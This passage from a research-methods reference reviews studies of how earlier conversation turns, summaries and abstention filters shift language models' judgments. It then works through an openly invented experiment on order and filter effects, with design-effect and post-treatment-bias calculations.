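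### Real conversations with less history

In those tasks, every user message contained information the model needed, which is not always true in real conversations. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) used 350 real conversations of 5 to 10 exchanges each and had four models answer the user's later messages with different amounts of history. GPT-5 then compared each answer with the same model's answer given the full history. The table shows how many of the four models answered about as well with less history.

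| What the model could read besides the current message | Quality | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| All user messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Only the previous exchange | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| All user messages, with a placeholder for each reply | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

"About as good" is a lenient standard, because it includes cases where the answer with full history won significantly more often, as long as the two 95% intervals were no more than 10 points apart. But the summaries and the previous exchange used only about an eighth of the context. The summaries also made answers about 25% shorter, because models that saw their own full earlier replies tended to repeat them.

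Despite the paper's title, the replies in the main experiment came from whichever model the user had originally talked to. When the tested models were given their own replies instead, keeping only the user messages often worked about as well as keeping the whole conversation.

Much of the history was unnecessary, since 36.4% of the later messages made sense without it. A claim that a researcher states in full also makes sense on its own, so deleting the history should do the least harm there.

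Keeping the replies can also make later answers worse, a problem Huang and colleagues call context pollution. In one conversation, a user asked for code to group data with one method, then later asked for a different method. The model carried over a setting that suited only the first method, which caused a bug. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as the judge, flagged pollution in 14.3% of GPT-5.2's answers.

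The researchers then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and the pollution disappeared in all 96 cases they rechecked. They conclude that the content of the replies causes pollution, not the length of the context. That is probably right, but this test could hardly have failed, because they define pollution as something carried over from an earlier reply, and the new history no longer contained those replies. A better test would also count any new errors that the unrelated text caused.

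Huang and colleagues also trained a small classifier to decide, message by message, whether the model needs its earlier replies. With the classifier, the model kept over 99% of its full-history performance but still used 87% of the tokens.

### When the last message is not the whole question

Suppose someone asks for a travel laptop, adds a budget, rejects one suggestion and then asks, "Which is better?" A model that sees only this last question can't answer it. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (Tannenbaum, 2026) gives this example and measures how often the missing turns matter. GPT-5.4-mini answered the last message of 180 real conversations three times, once with the full conversation, once with a summary of the earlier turns in at most 160 words, and once with the last message alone. The model that wrote the summary never saw the last message, so it couldn't tailor the summary to it.

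GPT-5.5 judged whether the answers differed enough to change what the user would do, for instance by recommending different products. It also rated how well each answer met the request, from 0 to 4. The figures are weighted to represent all 1,928 eligible conversations.

| Compared with the full conversation | Materially different answers | Loss in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Last message alone | 44.7% | 0.49 |
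| Last message and summary | 30.8% | 0.01 |

The summary restored the average quality, but 30.8% of the answers still differed. Tannenbaum concludes that a good summary isn't interchangeable with the conversation. However, each version produced only one answer, so the results don't show how often two answers to the same full conversation would differ. If that happened a quarter of the time, chance would account for most of the 30.8%. Among messages that showed few signs of depending on earlier turns, 31.0% of answers differed without the history and 24.6% with the summary, which also suggests that some of the differences are due to chance.

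The full conversation produced the better answer in 36.2% of cases and the worse one in 6.0%. The average rating was 0.49 lower with the last message alone. This is better evidence that the last message was often not enough, because chance differences largely cancel in an average.

When a claim depends on earlier turns, a researcher can easily rewrite it to stand alone. For example, "That explains the drop" can become "the town's buses lost passengers because fares went up." Evidence in the history is harder to handle. If the history contains passenger counts that justify less confidence in the claim, a fresh context removes that justified change along with any drift. Putting the counts into the new prompt with the claim avoids this. The difference between the model's answer to that prompt and its answer after the full conversation is then a much better measure of drift, because both answers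 rest on the same evidence.

### Harmless additions and the format of the history

Removing only the parts of a history that argue for something may not be enough, because even turns that change nothing can lower accuracy. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 414 tasks. The models solved 91.73% when the whole task came in one message and 55.43% when it came over several turns. When the user also asked two questions about a requirement they had already stated, without changing it, accuracy fell further, to 51.00%.

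All eight models lost accuracy, but very unevenly. The results for each model and type of task imply that, with the clarifying questions, the models lost 147 correct answers out of 3,312. Of these, 83 came from the programming tasks of three models, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemma 4. Without those three sets of tasks, accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points. In the programming tasks, the questions were about the name of the function to be written, and a program with the wrong name failed, so small naming errors may explain part of the large drops. The models also replied to each question, so the experiment doesn't show whether the questions or the replies lowered accuracy.

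Unrelated history can also lower a model's accuracy. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context*, Hankache, Acheampong and colleagues (2025) asked six models 198 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark after up to 64,000 tokens of other text. When that text came from other people's chats, every model was less accurate at the longest length. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.8%, while Claude Haiku's fell by only about one percentage point.

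The most dramatic result came when the science questions followed quiz questions on subjects such as law and history, with the instructions only at the very beginning. Gemini Flash's score fell from 47.6% to 12.8%, a relative drop of 73%. Hankache and colleagues found that the main cause was answers in the wrong format, which their scoring didn't recognize. This explains how the score could fall below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. When they repeated the instructions just before the question, Gemini Flash scored 43.8%. Repeating the instructions and counting unreadable answers separately therefore helps researchers avoid mistaking a formatting problem for a change of judgment.

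How a history is laid out also matters. In *KnowMT-Bench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked models 801 questions about medicine, finance and law, either alone or after one to four related questions that the model had answered itself. They scored each answer on how many of the required facts it contained and how many of its statements the reference answer supported. Twelve of the 13 models scored lower after the earlier questions.

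The researchers then pasted the same history and the final question into one long prompt. The answers scored higher than with separate turns or with the question alone. They used less text for each correct fact but contradicted the reference more often. Chen and colleagues suggest that separate turns make a model more cautious. Comparisons of judgments should use the same format throughout, because pasting a conversation into a prompt can change the answer even when the content stays the same.

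A corrected or condensed history can also help. On 100 finance questions, the researchers replaced the earlier answers of Qwen2.5-7B with ones that people had checked against evidence. The model then did better than with its own answers or with no history. The larger Qwen2.5-32B scored 22.9 with no history, 22.1 with the full history, and 24.1 with either a summary or a selection of relevant parts. Telling the model to rely mainly on its own knowledge didn't help (21.9).

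### Balancing an effect and removing it

Counterbalancing keeps the history but spreads its effect evenly. If a model judges 30 proposals in many random orders, no proposal follows strong ones more often than the others do, so the average verdicts can be compared fairly. In any single order, though, the previous verdict can still affect the next one. Li and Ding's judges were less likely to accept a proposal right after accepting another, and when the batch is shuffled, chance determines which verdict a proposal follows. One shuffle is enough for estimating the overall acceptance rate, but not for deciding whether to fund a particular proposal.

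Averaging over many orders helps with a single item, but it requires judging the whole batch many times. The result still reflects a typical batch rather than a fresh context. Suppose a model calls a claim valid 70% of the time in a fresh context, 75% after weak arguments and 55% after strong ones. Averaging the last two equally gives 65%, which removes the effect of order but is still 5 points below the fresh-context rate. Temkit's data suggest that the remaining shift can be large, since by the study's formula even evenly split histories made "yes" about 10 points more likely. Its results for sorted and alternating batches give no reason to expect that mixing the items would remove this shift.

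### Statistical corrections

Two other methods leave the conversation as it is and work on the answers. Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025), in *B-score*, asked a model the same question in 30 new conversations and then 30 times in a row in a single conversation, where it could see its earlier answers. For each possible answer a, the score is

B(a) = P(a | separate conversations) − P(a | one conversation)

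When asked for a random digit, GPT-4o chose 7 about 70% of the time in separate conversations and about 10% of the time when asked repeatedly in one conversation, so B(7) is about 0.6. Vo and colleagues read a high score as a sign of bias that the model corrects when its earlier answers are in the conversation. A score near zero means that the model has a stable preference, gives the correct answer in both settings or was unbiased to begin with.

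This score is the shift defined at the start of this reference with the sign reversed, for a history made up of the same question and the model's own answers. The two measures differ in whether the fresh conversations or the long one is assumed to give better answers. For random digits, the long conversation is clearly better, because the model can pick digits it hasn't used yet. For a claim, being asked 30 times may suggest to the model that its answer was wrong, and a high score could then reflect drift in the long conversation instead of bias in the fresh ones. On hard factual questions, such as the 50th decimal digit of pi, GPT-4o gave its most common answer 68% of the time in fresh conversations and 39% of the time in the long one. The drop shows that the model was unsure, but it doesn't show which answer was right.

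The score is therefore more useful for flagging doubtful answers than for correcting them. Using it to decide which answers to accept raised the accuracy of those decisions by 9.3 points on the researchers' own questions and by 2.9 points on standard benchmarks. This design requires 60 answers per question, and Vo and colleagues list the extra sampling as a drawback.

The other method does change the answers. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, correct a model's general preference for certain options, such as "no" over "yes". They take about 100 questions with known answers, balanced so that each option is right equally often, and compute the average log probability that the model gives to each option. They then subtract this average for every new question:

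corrected score = log P(option | question) − average log P(option | calibration questions)

The option with the highest corrected score becomes the answer. In the best case, this correction raised a small Llama model's accuracy on yes-or-no reading questions from 59.0% to 87.9%. On four-option questions, where the model had little preference that needed correcting, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

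A correction of this kind can remove the average effect of a history, but not its particular effect on an individual claim. Suppose a model has no general preference in a fresh context, and a history lowers the log odds of "valid" by 0.8 on average. The correction then adds 0.8 to the log odds for every claim. The table shows two claims that the history affected differently.

| | Fresh context | After the history | After the correction |
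|---|---|---|---|
| Claim lowered by 2.0 | 73% | 27% | 45% |
| Claim not affected | 62% | 62% | 79% |

The average is right even though both individual judgments are wrong. The first claim is still on the wrong side of 50%, and the second is now further from its fresh-context value than before.

The correction also depends on the exact prompt. When Bhatt and Ivanova calculated it with one prompt format and applied it to another, it kept at least 80% of its benefit in only 65 of 624 cases. They didn't test long conversations, but a new history changes the prompt much more than their formats did, so each history would probably need its own correction. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities.

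### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | What it removes | What it costs | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context for each claim | All earlier turns, including relevant evidence | Restating the instructions, claim and evidence each time | Effects of wording, labels and option order |
| Shuffled or balanced batches | Consistent advantages of position | Many orders, if single verdicts matter | The effect on each verdict, and any shift common to all orders |
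| Neutral text in place of the model's replies | Its earlier verdicts and mistakes, but also useful work | Very little | The user's claims and any documents |
| Summaries | Most of the length and detail | One extra call per reply or conversation | Whatever the summary repeats |
| B-score | Nothing, since it only flags answers | 60 answers per question | The whole effect |
| RBCorr | The average preference for an option | About 100 questions with known answers for each prompt | Effects specific to one claim |

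Asking each question in a fresh context can take less input than asking them all in one conversation. In the simulated election survey by Kreutner and colleagues, separate conversations needed about half as much input as one long conversation, because in a long conversation the model processes all the earlier turns again for every question.

Dropping the model's replies takes almost no work, but it suits histories in which the replies are the problem. It would leave a user's repeated false claim in place, and in Shnaidman's tests models recovered reliably only when the pressure was gone. It also removes answers that the user's later messages refer to.

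Summaries keep more of what the question needs, but someone has to choose what to include. If the model writes the summary after its judgment has drifted, it may leave out evidence against its new view or record its verdict as a settled fact. When the evidence is short enough, copying it word for word into a fresh context, without anyone's conclusions, avoids both problems. A person, or a model that hasn't read the conversation's verdicts, still has to choose which evidence to copy.

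## An order and filter experiment for a model, worked through with numbers

The experiment below varies the history and the filter together, which none of the experiments described so far does, and includes a control for having any history at all, which few of them do. Nobody has run it, and all of its results are invented to show how to calculate the effects and where the calculation can go wrong.

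### The design

The researcher collects 200 claims on unrelated subjects, each with a few sentences of evidence. One of them might be the claim that a town's buses lost passengers because fares went up. The model judges every claim in four conditions:

1. Fresh context: no earlier turns.
2. Unrelated talk: 20 factual questions with their answers.
3. Mostly accepted: 20 other claims, each with a verdict that the researcher has written into the history as the model's reply. Eighteen of the verdicts are "valid" and two are "not valid".
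4. Mostly rejected: the same 20 claims with the opposite verdicts.

In a fresh context, the model is undecided on each of the 20 earlier claims, so neither verdict is plainly wrong. The instructions state that earlier verdicts carry no information about later claims.

In half of the conversations, the model has to answer "valid" or "not valid". In the other half, a filter question comes first: "Do you have enough information to judge this claim?" The model gives a verdict only if it answers yes.

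The model judges each claim ten times in each of the eight combinations, which makes 16,000 conversations. The letter A stands for "valid" in five of the ten and "not valid" in the other five. Each history has ten versions, and each claim follows each version once.

Most of these choices respond to a fault in an earlier experiment:

| Choice | Earlier fault |
|---|---|
| Unrelated talk as a separate condition | Temkit's "neutral" histories consisted of verdicts, and only two models got unrelated talk |
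| The same outcome, "valid", in every condition | Temkit's score tracked "no" after some histories and "yes" after others |
| The same earlier claims with opposite verdicts | Li and Ding couldn't separate the last verdict from the quality of the last proposal |
| Letters swapped, with the printed order random | Kang's swap changed the letter and the position together |
| Only claims that divided the model in a pilot run | Kang's model was nearly certain on 17 of 18 pairs |
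| A second run in fresh contexts | Geng and colleagues reported no repeat of the question with nothing in between |
| Versions with and without a filter | Wilcox and colleagues had no version without the option to abstain |
| Unreadable answers included in every total | Temkit dropped 9.7% of answers in fresh contexts but 6.3% after mostly negative histories |

### Three quantities

The first two quantities are differences between conditions:

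effect of any history = P(valid | unrelated talk) − P(valid | fresh context)

effect of polarity = P(valid | mostly accepted) − P(valid | mostly rejected)

A positive polarity effect is assimilation, and a negative one is contrast. The third quantity is the change that the filter makes to each of these:

filter change = effect with the filter − effect without it

In the filter half, P(valid) is the share of "valid" answers among all answers, including those where the model declined to judge. The table gives the invented results in percent.

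| | Fresh context | Unrelated talk | Mostly accepted | Mostly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter: "valid" | 68 | 70 | 64 | 72 |
| Filter: passed | 70 | 74 | 85 | 85 |
| Filter: "valid", of all answers | 56 | 59 | 60 | 66 |

Without the filter, the effect of any history is 70 − 68 = +2 points, and the effect of polarity is 64 − 72 = −8 points, a contrast effect. With the filter, they are +3 and −6, so the filter changes them by +1 and +2.

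The researcher should also report the −8 separately for each assignment of letters, because opposite results can cancel in the average.

### How much 2,000 answers are worth

Each percentage in the table is based on 2,000 answers, but the ten answers about the same claim tend to agree with each other. The within-claim correlation, ρ, measures this agreement as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between claims. Ten answers about one claim are as informative as answers about ten different claims if ρ is 0, but only as informative as a single answer if ρ is 1, because the model then gives the same answer every time.

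Researchers who randomize whole school classes or clinics have the same problem, since students in one class resemble each other. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the usual correction, the design effect. With m answers per claim, it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten answers and a correlation of 0.5, this is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 2,000 answers therefore carry as much information as 2,000 / 5.5 ≈ 364 independent ones. For a share of 70%, the standard errors are

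treating all answers as independent: √(0.7 × 0.3 / 2,000) = 1.0 points

after the correction: √(0.7 × 0.3 / 364) = 2.4 points

Asking about each claim 100 times instead of ten would raise the effective number only from 364 to 396, and no amount of repetition could raise it above 400. Spreading the same 2,000 answers over 400 claims, with five answers each, would raise it to 667.

The correction can be large. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the standard error on one reading test tripled once he accounted for several questions sharing the same passage. Temkit also used the design effect, and estimated that the 8,387 scores in the main experiment provided about as much information as 870 independent ones.

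### Comparing each claim with itself

If the researcher used different claims in the two conditions, the standard error of the difference would be √2 × 2.4 = 3.4 points. Much of that error would come from chance differences in how easy the two sets of claims were to accept. Using the same claims in both conditions removes that source of error.

The gain depends on how well a claim's acceptance rate in one condition predicts its rate in the other. At 70% "valid", the variance of a single answer is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. With ρ = 0.5, half of this (0.105) lies between claims and half within them. Averaging ten answers divides the second half by ten, so the variance of a claim's average is 0.105 + 0.0105 = 0.1155. Suppose the claims' underlying acceptance rates in the two conditions have a correlation of 0.8. Then

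standard error = √((2 × 0.1155 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.105) / 200) = 1.8 points

The researcher would need about 730 claims per condition, instead of 200, to get the same precision with different claims in each condition. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a similar example with two models and 164 programming problems. Comparing the models problem by problem reduces the standard error of their difference from 6 points to 4, and also averaging repeated answers reduces it to 1 or 2.

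### Several versions of each history

The standard error of 1.8 points accounts only for the choice of claims and the randomness of the answers. The specific text of a history can also shift the answers, and every claim that follows it shares that shift. Suppose the acceptance rate varies across versions of the same kind of history with a standard deviation of 3 points. With one version of each history, the standard error of the polarity effect would be 4.6 points, and an effect of −8 could be chance. With ten versions of each, the standard error would fall to 2.2 points.

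Even a very weak correlation between answers can make the standard error much larger when many of them share a history. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* calculates that a correlation of 0.01 makes the standard error 3.3 times as large when 1,000 observations share a cluster. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in two applications because they ignored variation from choices such as prompt wording.

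With ten versions, the 95% interval for the polarity effect runs from about −12 to −4 points, so the effect is clearly negative. The interval for the effect of having any history runs from −2 to +6, so the experiment hasn't detected an effect but hasn't ruled out one of 5 points. The filter's changes of +1 and +2 could also easily be due to chance, since each has a standard error of roughly 3 points if the errors in the two halves are independent.

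The second run in fresh contexts checks the whole procedure. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this a null test, because two samples from an unchanged model should differ only by chance. Here the two runs should agree to within 2 points about 95% of the time. A larger gap could mean that the provider changed the model between runs.

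### How a filter can reverse the result

An easy mistake is to look only at the claims that pass the filter. The next table compares the fresh context with the history in which most claims were rejected.

| | Fresh context | Mostly rejected | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the filter | 70% | 85% | +15 |
| "Valid", of those that passed | 80% | 78% | −2 |
| "Valid", of all | 56% | 66% | +10 |
| "Not valid", of all | 14% | 19% | +5 |

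Among the claims that pass, the model seems to have become slightly stricter. Over all claims, it says "valid" 10 points more often.

The 2-point drop comes from comparing two different sets of claims. Suppose, for simplicity, that each claim either always passes or never passes in a given condition, and that every claim that passes without the history also passes with it. Then 140 claims pass both times, and 30 pass only after the history. If the model accepts half of the 30 new claims, its acceptance rate for the original 140 must have risen from 80% to 84% to produce the overall 78%. The model has become more lenient toward the claims it was already willing to judge, but it accepts the new ones less often, which lowers the average.

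The percentages in the table don't show this. The rate for the original 140 would have fallen by about 7 points if the model had accepted all of the newcomers, and risen by about 14 if it had accepted none.

Conversation history changes which questions a model answers. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini became less likely to decline an unanswerable question when the earlier questions had been answerable. After a series of unanswerable questions, it declined about as often as before.

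Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, found that seeing an earlier wrong answer can make a model abstain either less or more often. They gave four open models hard search questions after a turn containing a wrong answer that the same model had given earlier. When the supplied passages were on topic but didn't contain the solution, Google's Gemma abstained 31.9 points less often if the wrong answer was stated confidently as its own reply. OpenAI's gpt-oss abstained 41.3 points more often when a user insisted on the wrong answer and asked for confirmation. Some of that increase may come from the request for confirmation, since the researchers changed the speaker and the wording together.

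The new answers also weren't a random sample. Gemma abstained on 383 questions when the history contained no wrong answer. After the confident statement, it answered 191 of those questions, 160 of them with the wrong answer from the history. Pagadala and colleagues therefore warn that results from only the questions a model answered don't measure the effect of the history.

Ignoring abstentions can also hide part of a loss. When gpt-oss had passages containing the solution, the insisting user lowered its accuracy by 12.6 points, mostly because the model abstained more often. On the questions it answered, accuracy fell by only about 5 points.

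Political scientists call this mistake conditioning on a post-treatment variable, which means selecting cases by something the experiment has changed. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, found it in nearly half of 75 experimental articles from three leading journals. They show that it can cause an error of any size, in either direction.

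*Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments* (Coppock, 2018) reanalyzed an experiment in which American election officials received emails from people with Latino or non-Latino white names. Officials answered 64.8% of the emails from Latino names and 70.5% of those from white names. Among the replies, those to Latino names were 3.5 points less likely to be friendly, a difference that could be due to chance. When Coppock counted a missing reply as not friendly, the gap grew to 6.1 points and was statistically significant. For officials who would have answered either name, the data were consistent with any effect on friendliness from −66 to +65 points, because nobody can observe how the same official would have treated the other email.

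### Sorting the claims before the history

Counting all claims, as Coppock did with the missing replies, avoids the selection error, but the resulting +10 combines a change in judgment with a change in willingness to judge. Without the filter, the share of "valid" verdicts rises only from 68% to 72%. If the filter only replaces some verdicts with refusals, the other 6 points come from claims the model would have called valid in the fresh context if it had been forced to answer.

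A model allows a better solution than the officials did, because it can judge the same claim under every condition. The researcher can sort the claims by the model's filter answers in the fresh context, which no history can have affected. The researcher can then compare the verdicts from the half of the experiment without a filter, where every claim has a verdict in every condition.

| Filter answer in fresh context | Share of claims | "Valid": fresh | "Valid": mostly accepted | "Valid": mostly rejected | Polarity effect |
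|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information | 70% | 80% | 79% | 84% | −5 |
| Not enough | 30% | 40% | 29% | 44% | −15 |
| All claims | 100% | 68% | 64% | 72% | −8 |

In this invented case, the contrast is three times as strong for the claims that the model would have declined to judge if allowed as it is for the others. Excluding those claims would reduce the overall contrast from 8 points to 5, but would also discard 30% of the verdicts.

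The simpler comparison is a less reliable measure of what the filter achieves. Over all claims, the polarity effect was −8 without the filter and −6 with it. But 15% of the claims got no verdict after either kind of history, and removing 15% of the verdicts at random would shrink the effect from −8 to −6.8 without making the remaining verdicts any steadier.

### What the design cannot decide

The shifts qualify as drift only because the histories contain no evidence about the 200 claims. If the history included passenger counts for the town's buses, the same calculations would still give the size of the shift, but not how much of it the counts justified.

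Also presenting the counts in a fresh context would separate the effect of the conversation from that of the evidence. It wouldn't show whether the model weighs the evidence correctly, because a model can misread passenger counts in a new conversation too.

The polarity effect also does not show which answer is better. The model accepts 64% of the claims after one history and 72% after the other, and either figure could be closer to the truth. The researcher could also compare accuracy on claims with known answers, but on disputed claims the experiment can establish only that the verdict depends on something that should not matter.

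The filter answers are similarly ambiguous. A model may pass more claims after 20 recorded verdicts because it requires less information, or because the history contains no example of declining. Adding a few refusals to the recorded replies would test the second explanation.

Both histories contain the same earlier claims, so comparing them isolates the effect of the verdicts. In a real conversation, though, a run of rejections usually follows a run of weak claims, and the weak claims may themselves make the next one look better. Measuring that effect would take another pair of histories, with strong claims in one, weak claims in the other, and no verdicts in either.
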